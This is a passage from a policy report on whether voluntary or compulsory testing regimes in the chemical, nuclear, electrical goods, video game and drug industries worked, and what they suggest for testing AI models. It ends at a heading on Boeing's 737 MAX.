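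In 1996 the association added reviews by industry peers. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) explains that these were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the plants called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

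### Members against non-members

Poor paperwork does not prove that members polluted more. To find out whether they did, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of emissions, for 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the plants. The study compared them with the other chemical firms in the register.

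King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because the register covers everything from food colouring to phosgene, a poison gas used in war. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers emergency rules, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each narrow sector, they then estimated the expected emissions, *E\**, of a plant with a given number of employees. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, *E − E\**, in standard deviations. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with more weight on larger plants.

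Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found that members' scores improved by 0.045 standard deviations less each year, after allowing for size, public visibility, current emissions and type of business. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were not getting dirtier. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. One explanation King and Lenox offered is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. If so, it did some good that would not show up in a comparison between members and non-members.

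A more basic weakness of the comparison is that members and non-members differed from the start. Firms that emitted more than expected were more likely to join, as were firms in dirtier sectors. To remove fixed differences between firms, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. In this comparison, membership had no statistically significant effect. But this method relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

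In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it is already doing some of the work. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Economists call this kind of outside influence an instrument. If plants that became members for such reasons are no cleaner than similar plants outside, the programme probably doesn't work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used firms' membership in the association before Responsible Care existed, because those firms could not have joined for the sake of the programme.

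The method assumes that Dow's experience in New Jersey does not make it cheaper for the company to clean up in Louisiana. If it did, members' plants would look cleaner for a reason unrelated to the programme. This would make Responsible Care seem more effective than it was, so it cannot explain a poor result.

Self-regulation did not appear to reduce pollution. The working paper, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reliable sign that membership reduced air pollution per employee. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to roughly four years of progress. Because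 the estimates changed considerably between the two versions, the evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

### Joining for cover

Researchers have offered two explanations for this failure, and they can both be true. The first is that a poor performer has the most to gain from looking like everybody else. Membership let a dirty company tell a court or a campaigner that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compared this to insurance, and called the programme a possible "smoke screen" because it hid differences that outsiders could have used to identify the worst companies. This protection gave a company less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

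The membership figures fit this account, but dirty companies may also have joined because they had the most to learn from the association's workshops, a reason King and Lenox also listed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found some support for this, since the programme's effect was better at plants that had polluted heavily the year before. But if the dirtiest plants learned something while cleaner ones relaxed, the relaxation had a much larger effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that if all 884 non-member plants had joined in 1999, pollution per employee would have risen significantly at 377 of them and fallen significantly at 17.

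Companies were also more likely to join if they were large, had famous names or made mostly chemicals. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies and brands they recognised.) These companies had a reputation to protect, so a wish to hide cannot explain why every member joined.

### One reputation for everyone

The second explanation concerns the reputation the companies shared. After Bhopal, the public blamed the industry as a whole, so every company had an interest in how the others behaved. *Banks' Reputation Commons*, drawing on work by Michael Barnett and Andrew King, calls an industry's reputation an intangible commons. Like a shared pasture, it benefits all its users, and each is tempted to take more than they put in. A chemical company that cut its emissions paid the full cost but shared the improved reputation with its competitors, so it could save money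 by doing nothing and still benefit from any goodwill the others earned. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the same imbalance, in which the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

Unlike overfishing, which depletes a shared stock of fish whether or not anyone notices, emissions harmed chemical companies' shared reputation only if people noticed and minded. King and Lenox pointed out that the association could therefore protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct.

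This may be why the programme seems to have done better on accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, so the company bears much more of the loss. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership prevented about three such accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. On either estimate, the programme appears to have worked better, still without penalties, where companies had their own reasons to be careful.

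The improvement may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995–2010, they found no significant effect on accidents. They suggested that only early members had benefited, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### The industry's reply and the move to outside auditors

The industry told its critics that Responsible Care had changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. He noted that a United Nations summit had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, called the move to mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable, even if the industry had started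 the programme to head off regulation.

Between 1990 and 2000, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among the programme's members and by 2.6% among non-members. But members had larger plants and had started out dirtier, and their advantage disappeared when they were compared with equivalent plants. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry as a whole had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

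*Environmental Ethics* concludes that self-regulation could do some of the work of government regulation, but not nearly enough. Its author observed the programme for seven years as an outside member of the association's Public Advisory Panel, which the association abolished in 2000.

The association did, however, switch to outside auditing. It approved the change in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. Every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. King wrote in Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

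Later studies did not find the improvement he hoped for. They compared how members' plants changed after 2005 with how other chemical plants changed. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result proves that the reform had no effect.

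One likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting goals and checking progress, which it could have without emitting less. King and Lenox had called for "informed outsiders" who could both judge a company's performance and impose penalties. Certification brought in outsiders but let companies choose their own targets. By then the law had also come to require much of what the programme asked for, according to Li and colleagues, which left less for an auditor to add.

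### Would a few large AI companies do better?

Responsible Care is a single case, and King and Lenox warned against drawing general conclusions from it. The studies also cover only the American version. *Voluntary Codes*, which describes the Canadian programme, notes that industry associations in many countries do not even require their members to take part.

The result should carry over to an AI agreement if companies set their own targets and assess their own performance, if they lose nothing by falling short, and if most of the harm falls on other people. Having fewer companies doesn't change this. A company's own safety framework closely resembles the early Responsible Care codes. A shared agreement could even make things worse if customers and politicians treated signing it as proof that a company was careful and stopped asking what each company had tested. By the same reasoning, voluntary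 testing should work best for faults that annoy paying customers or damage the company's own systems, just as self-regulation seems to have worked best for chemical accidents.

The comparison is weaker where a few companies make up most of an industry. A company with a large share of the market loses a great deal when the industry's reputation suffers, while one small chemical firm among 1,500 loses almost nothing. The large company may therefore find it worthwhile to be careful even if others are not, as King and Lenox argued about Du Pont. A handful of companies can also watch each other more easily, and the public can tell them apart, so carelessness is harder to hide. Yet the chemical data give little support to the argument about size, because Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme's effect did not vary significantly with the size of the firm. King and Lenox thought that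 nuclear power had done better for several reasons, including the small number of companies and a government regulator that could punish them.

Close attention helps only if observers can measure what matters. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions data for individual plants, which companies had to report by law, and they noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies attract far more press coverage than most chemical firms did, but there is no comparable record of how dangerous each model is or how carefully its maker tested it. Even OpenAI's and UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggested opposite conclusions. Although researchers had much better data on the chemical industry, they did not publish evidence until 2000, eleven years after Responsible Care began, that the programme was not making its members cleaner any faster than other companies.

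## What made voluntary standards bind in nuclear power, electrical goods and video games?

Chemical companies lost almost nothing if they fell short of Responsible Care. The American nuclear power, electrical goods and video game industries also wrote their own rules, but a company that ignored them could lose its insurance, its place in shops or its access to customers. Insurers, retailers and business partners usually imposed these losses, rather than the bodies that wrote the rules. In nuclear power, a government regulator could also close the plant.

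### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The plant contained the damage, but the American nuclear industry stopped expanding for more than thirty years, and utilities that ran their plants well suffered with the rest. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of what came next, Rees argued that the utilities united against the threat from unsafe operators in their own industry.

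That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards, and had also asked for strict standards from the federal regulator. INPO writes its criteria with the utilities, and every utility with a nuclear plant is a member. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a set of slides by a former head of INPO, lists an ultimatum on membership among the reasons INPO worked.

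*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest short description of INPO's inspections. The commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. About 20 people inspect each of 66 sites every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for a single inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write and review their findings. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim at ticking boxes. Utilities pay according to how many reactors they own, and in 2010 the budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor. INPO could match industry salaries, which government inspectorates often cannot.

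INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the 26 chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. Anyone with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment among chief executives, but its members assessed their own performance. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units (Claims Journal, 2010).

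Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, covers damage to nuclear plants and interruptions to their power. Sites with top INPO grades pay lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and NEIL would probably soon discuss removing its cover. No utility had tried to leave by the time the oil spill commission reported.

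A different pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers claims by the public against a plant. It grew out of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance and committed the government to covering larger losses. This pool also inspects plants, and it adds surcharges for poor engineering. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that the surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports and with an INPO safety index, which INPO usually keeps private. The insurer, the regulator and INPO therefore tend to agree on which plants are worse, which is some evidence that the grades reflect real differences between plants.

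The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, does its own inspections and can shut plants down. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. But Claims Journal argued that INPO worked because chief executives were involved and its private reviews were tough, not because of federal authority or costly penalties.

### Peach Bottom, step by step

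Philadelphia Electric ran and partly owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The oil spill commission presented Peach Bottom as the case in which INPO proved its power, but documents from the time contradict its claim that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the events in a letter dated 11 January 1988, which Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC for Philadelphia Electric.

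In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant the lowest grade, 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and met both men privately in April 1986. The NRC's senior staff complained in June, and its chairman met the chief executive in November. Pate described the management as defensive. The plant kept running, and after an inspection in October 1986 INPO raised its grade to 4.

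Operators began sleeping in the control room at about that time, if not earlier. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) says the regulator received a report of this on 24 March 1987. Seven days later it ordered the one working reactor to shut down within 36 hours. It had found that control room staff had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly at night.

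The report came from General Electric engineers. Philadelphia Electric had hired six of them in late 1986 to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. They told the company's management what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC.

INPO gave Peach Bottom its worst grade, a 5, about fifteen months before the shutdown but did not get the plant fixed, and then missed the worst misconduct. A 5 did not trigger a shutdown in 1986, though according to the oil spill commission it does now. In November 1984 Philadelphia Electric had agreed to a request from the insurer, NEIL, to receive INPO's evaluations, yet none of the 31 entries in Pate's chronology records any action by NEIL.

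INPO achieved more after the NRC had closed the plant. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. An inspection the next month returned Peach Bottom to category 5. In December INPO insisted on seeing the company's own interviews with staff. One witness said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights. In a January letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed headquarters. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's other owners.

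By March the president had retired and the chief executive had announced he would leave in April, according to a press release that Paquette (1988), the new president, sent to the regulator. The NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest yet, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC did not let the plant restart until April 1989.

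For a large utility, two years without selling the plant's electricity was a much heavier penalty than $1.25 million. Only the NRC could impose it, and INPO's criticism counted for more once Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart. The case also shows a limit of peer inspection. INPO's visiting teams saw weak management early, but it took outside engineers who were there night after night to report the sleeping. Yet Pate wrote that resentment of these engineers had probably made the operators' behaviour worse, and he advised the company to minimise monitoring outside the normal chain of command.

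### Safer plants, secret grades

American nuclear plants did improve. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in a measure of workers' collective radiation exposure since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Researchers could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but every nuclear utility joined INPO. Ellis's slides describe self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

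The grades are also secret, on the argument that managers speak more frankly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. Public Citizen, a consumer group, compared 56 of INPO's reports with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems in all eight areas INPO had evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Congress's audit office, GAO (1991), found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight, but recommended that the NRC publish its own safety warnings even when INPO had already alerted the plants privately. The following year, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports from the public (ELR, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, 1992).

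The NRC knew about the problems at Peach Bottom despite INPO's secrecy, since its own staff were complaining to the company at the same time as INPO. But the secrecy kept people near the plant from learning that the industry's inspectors had put it in their lowest category.

### Electrical goods: a private test that shops and inspectors demand

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests products before anyone sells them. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down. UL writes and publishes safety standards with the help of panels that include manufacturers and regulators. A manufacturer sends in samples, and engineers overload and overheat them. If the samples pass, the product may carry UL's mark. Inspectors visit the factory unannounced to check that the goods still match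 the samples, and UL can withdraw the mark if they don't.

No general federal law requires household appliances to carry a certification mark from UL or a similar laboratory. But many large shops refuse to stock electrical goods without one, and most American states and cities have adopted an electrical code that leads building inspectors to look for certified equipment. Federal workplace rules also require certification by a recognised laboratory for many kinds of equipment. A manufacturer can therefore decline the test but will struggle to sell the product.

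The manufacturer pays for the test, which gives a laboratory a reason to be lenient. The published standard offers some protection, because another laboratory can repeat the test. UL also has thousands of customers, so losing one would hurt it much less than losing the trust of insurers and inspectors. The federal rules require recognised laboratories to be independent of the companies that make and sell the goods. Competition between laboratories keeps fees down but lets a manufacturer look for the most lenient tester. UL's own testing business has been a for-profit company since 2012.

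The system works less well for a new kind of product. When hoverboards began catching fire in 2015, UL had no standard for the complete device. It produced one within months. In February 2016 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal product safety agency, warned makers and sellers that it would treat boards that did not meet the standard as hazardous and might seize them at the border. The warning made the voluntary standard compulsory in practice, but only after the fires. Manufacturers recalled about half a million boards that July.

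Nobody can say with confidence how many fires UL has prevented, because wiring, fuses and building codes improved over the same decades. UL has an advantage over AI testers because its engineers can measure whether a plug overheats, and the plug sold in a shop will behave like the one in the laboratory.

### Video games: from 85% to 13%

In December 1993 American senators held hearings on violent video games, and soon proposed a government commission to oversee ratings. The industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994 to avoid such a commission. A publisher pays a fee, fills in a questionnaire and submits footage of the game's most extreme content. Trained raters then assign an age category, such as M (Mature) for people aged 17 and over. The console makers do not allow unrated games on their machines, and most large shops will not stock them.

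Rating a game did not stop shops from selling it to children. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013) recounts that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began examining how the entertainment industry marketed violence to children after President Clinton requested a study in June 1999. The FTC sent 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games.

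| FTC survey | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005–06 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

Six years after the industry set up the ratings, they had very little effect at the checkout. The Entertainment Merchants Association admitted in *FTC Survey* that the first results had been an unpleasant surprise and that retailers "were not doing a very good job". Game retailers later formed a council with the ESRB, which now sends its own undercover shoppers to members twice a year, according to ESRB's *FTC*.

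The details suggest that shops improved where somebody was checking. In its 2005–06 survey of 406 stores, the FTC found that national chains sold to 35% of the children and local or regional shops to 63%. FTC (2009) told Congress that GameStop and Target were by then turning away about nine in ten, while Toys "R" Us still sold to 44%. In 2012, the FTC reported, Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried. The same staff enforced both industries' ratings, so different checks or routines at the till explain the gap more easily than the chain's general sense of responsibility does.

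At a 13% success rate, a teenager who tried three similar shops would still have about a one in three chance of getting the game. The surveys measured only whether shops would sell, not whether the ratings were right. In 2005 players unlocked a sex scene hidden in the files of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The raters had missed it because they depended on what the publisher chose to disclose, and the publisher had not shown them the scene. The ESRB changed the rating to Adults Only and the big chains took the game off their shelves, which was a quick and expensive penalty.

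### What the threat of a law adds

| | Nuclear power | Electrical goods | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Higher premiums or lost cover; pressure from other chief executives; closure by the NRC | Shops and building inspectors refuse the product | Console makers and large shops refuse the game |
| Detection | Inspection every two years, besides the NRC's own | Laboratory tests and unannounced factory visits | Disclosure by the publisher; undercover shoppers |
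| Number of firms | 26 utilities | Thousands of manufacturers | Many publishers, but few console makers and national chains |
| Legal threat | A regulator that can close plants | Rules that already require certification for some uses | Bills to restrict sales, until a court ruling in 2011 |

Voluntary standards can evidently bind a large number of firms, since UL's system covers thousands. It is enough that the firms all have to sell through a smaller group that requires the test.

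The threat of legislation explains why the ESRB exists better than it explains why shops obeyed the ratings. The threat was strong in 1994, yet in 2000 a child could still buy almost any game. Sales to children fell sharply after the FTC began publishing the results of its checks on shops, but states were also passing laws against such sales in those years, so the two effects are hard to separate. In June 2011, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* removed most of the legal threat by striking down California's ban on selling violent games to minors. A year later, the FTC found that children could buy restricted games in 13% of attempts, the same as in 2010. This is limited evidence that shops would enforce the ratings without the threat, since it covers only a year and checking ages cost them little. Companies may be less likely to keep following a voluntary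 standard that costs them hundreds of millions of dollars.

Electric utilities behaved very differently over coal ash, the toxic residue of burning coal. The oil spill commission described how political opposition blocked federal and state rules, while the utilities relied on their industry group's voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. That same year, the Securities and Exchange Commission abandoned a voluntary programme under which large investment banks had assessed their own risks, and its chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". In both cases, government stopped checking because companies had promised to manage the risks themselves. The oil spill commission picked these failures as warnings, so they don't show how often voluntary plans fail.

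### Who could demand tests of AI models?

Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, and each could suffer for another's accident. But AI lacks most of the other conditions that Ellis thought made INPO hard to copy. Utilities served their own regions and competed little, their reactors were much alike, and they had few secrets to protect. Inspectors on loan from a rival AI company would see what the inspected company most wants to hide. The oil spill commission heard the same worry about offshore drilling. It also insisted that the oil industry's lobby group should not run a safety institute. The same advice applies to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

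Cloud providers come closest to the console makers, because they could refuse any model that an independent evaluator had not tested. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers on which AI companies train and run models, and they sell other companies' models on their platforms. But they also build models and have invested in AI companies, so requiring tests would delay their own products or those of companies they have invested in. Console makers publish games too and still insist on ratings, but a rating doesn't hold up a product worth billions. An AI company can also reach customers through its own website, so a refusal to list its model would hurt it less than a refusal to rent it computers. The providers' published terms deal mainly with what customers may do with a model, and there is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a provider refusing a frontier model for lack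 of outside testing.

Large customers can write testing into their contracts. The clearest example is the American government, which has a great deal of money to spend. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" uses of AI before putting them into service. But these tests check whether a system suits an agency's purpose, and the model will usually be on the market already. Private customers also tend to focus on their own needs. A bank will want to know whether a model leaks its data, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model helps somebody else make a virus.

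Insurers have the best record of making standards bind in the three older industries, and some have begun to act on AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched a standard in 2025 that combines audits and tests of AI agents with insurance. It mainly covers products that businesses build on existing models. Other insurers are limiting their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which protect insurers without requiring anyone to test. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough records of how a company governs its AI can improve its access to insurance. That is a reason to expect insurers to reward testing, but Responsible Care's auditors certified the same kind of records.

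Even a well-informed insurer charges only for losses it might have to pay. In the earlier example, a fair premium would rise by only the company's own expected loss of $100 million, so the company would still launch early to gain $300 million. Insurers may also be unable to cover the largest losses. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, requires at least €700 million from private insurance, with states adding at least €800 million in two further layers. The paper also predicts disputes about what counts as an AI incident.

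American nuclear operators must carry insurance by law, so an insurer's refusal to cover them can threaten their business. AI companies can release models without such insurance. If the law required it before release, an insurer that demanded independent tests could delay a launch, however much the company stood to gain from releasing early.

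## What has compulsory testing achieved and cost for drugs, aircraft and cars?

American law makes companies test some products before selling them. A new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A new car needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for its exhaust, though car makers certify crash safety themselves. Companies cannot legally sell a product without these tests, so they cannot gain by skipping them to launch early. But they still want approval quickly, and in each industry that pressure has at some point weakened the testing.

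### How drug makers came to bear the burden of proof

In 1937 an American company dissolved a medicine for infections in a poisonous liquid and sold it without checking whether the mixture was safe. More than a hundred people died, including children. Until then, federal law had dealt mainly with how companies labelled their drugs. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes how Congress responded in 1938 by banning companies from marketing a new drug until they had applied to the FDA with proof of its safety.

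Peltzman (1973) explains in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the 1938 law gave the FDA at most 180 days to refuse an application. Delay by the agency therefore favoured the company.

European doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was still asking the American distributor for more evidence when news of the defects arrived from Europe in late 1961, so the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the existing law. But that law hardly regulated experimental use, and the distributor had sent samples to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 Americans. A testing requirement for AI would have the same gap if it didn't cover previews for selected customers.

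The FDA had not rejected thalidomide, as the Cato Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, points out. The agency might well have approved the drug eventually. Americans were protected largely because the review took long enough for the danger to emerge in other countries. AI companies tend to launch in many countries at once, so a delay would less often let one country learn from another's experience.

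In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the time limit on the FDA's review, so a drug could no longer reach the market because the agency had run out of time. Companies now had to submit their plans for testing a drug on people, and the FDA could change or stop a trial at any point.

A drug usually goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for early signs that it works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients, usually assigned at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The FDA reviews the results but doesn't test drugs itself, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for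 emergency doctors. Even if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, that shows only that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000, so companies and the FDA keep looking for rarer harms after approval.

The burden of proof is on the drug company, so a drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. A similar rule for AI would stop a company from releasing a model with a result as unclear as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it could release if the government had to prove danger.

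### What did the 1962 law cost?

Companies introduced far fewer new drugs after 1962. The economist Peltzman counted drugs made of a single chemical that nobody had sold before, and found that an average of 41.5 a year were introduced between 1951 and 1962, but 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

To see whether the law was responsible, he used data for 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. By this estimate, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed, about 25 more than they did. A comparison with Britain gave similar results. America introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. For most of the second period, Britain had a voluntary system in which drug companies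 promised not to sell a new medicine against the advice of an expert committee.

Having fewer new drugs is a loss only if some of the missing ones would have worked. Peltzman used prescription data, and then experts' ratings of the drugs, to estimate what patients had gained and lost. He concluded that they lost far more by missing useful drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. Development also became slower and more expensive. According to an article published by the Cato Institute in 1985, developing a new drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

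The FDA and others replied that researchers had run out of easy discoveries. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed that earlier fall to changes in the market, but his model used only 15 years of data. The comparison with Britain supports him, because a shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries.

Another objection is that Peltzman used sales to value drugs, which overstates the value of a drug that doctors keep prescribing even though it doesn't work. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs that it had approved on safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, so doctors had been prescribing many drugs that didn't work. However, Peltzman's conclusion also held when he used experts' ratings instead of sales.

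His estimate also leaves out drug safety, and it measures only the cost of moving from one approval law to a stricter one. During the 1950s drug companies already needed the FDA's clearance on safety, yet reviews took about seven months on average and companies introduced record numbers of new drugs. Most proposals for testing AI are more like the 1938 law, because they would check whether a model is dangerous and let customers decide whether it is useful, so Peltzman's figures are a poor guide to their cost. Even so, seven months would be a long delay for an AI company whose American rivals are at most a few months behind.

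A review also does less harm when the regulator works quickly on a valuable product. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study, estimates that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

### Approvals before a deadline

By the early 1990s, drug companies and patients' groups were complaining about slow reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on applications by set deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law forced the agency to meet the deadlines, but it had a strong reason to, because its funding depended on an agreement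 with the industry.

Using records of new drugs approved since 1950, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that under the 1992 law the FDA's approvals bunched up in the weeks before deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by their makers for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious. Relias Media's *News Briefs* lists the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, among the drugs that the FDA approved at the deadline and companies later withdrew.

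Drugs that missed their deadlines did better than those approved just in time. If the result arose only because hard cases take longer to review and turn out worse, the late drugs should have had the worst record. The estimates are uncertain, though, because companies withdrew few drugs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.5 figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter and his co-authors corrected some errors but stood by their conclusion. In 2012 the FDA and the industry agreed to start the 10-month clock 60 days later for wholly new drugs, which gave reviewers more time.

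The study is still a good reason for caution about deadlines in AI testing laws. Companies that don't want to wait will press for short deadlines, and an agency with too few testers may then approve models it hasn't finished testing. The danger is greatest if a model may go on sale automatically when the deadline passes, as under the 1938 drug law.

The FDA has also sped up approvals by accepting weaker evidence. Under accelerated approval, which it began in 1992, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that researchers expect to predict a real benefit. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than one in ten newly approved drugs have used this route since then. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it modestly slowed tumour growth. A later trial found that patients lived no longer, and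 the agency revoked that approval in 2011. Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, stayed on the market for twelve years before the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*.

Most AI safety tests also rely on surrogates, such as breaking into a simulated network instead of attacking a real company. If a later trial shows that a drug's surrogate was misleading, the FDA can withdraw its approval. Nobody can run a comparable trial of whether a model helps people make a virus. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, no regulator can recall every copy.

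### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

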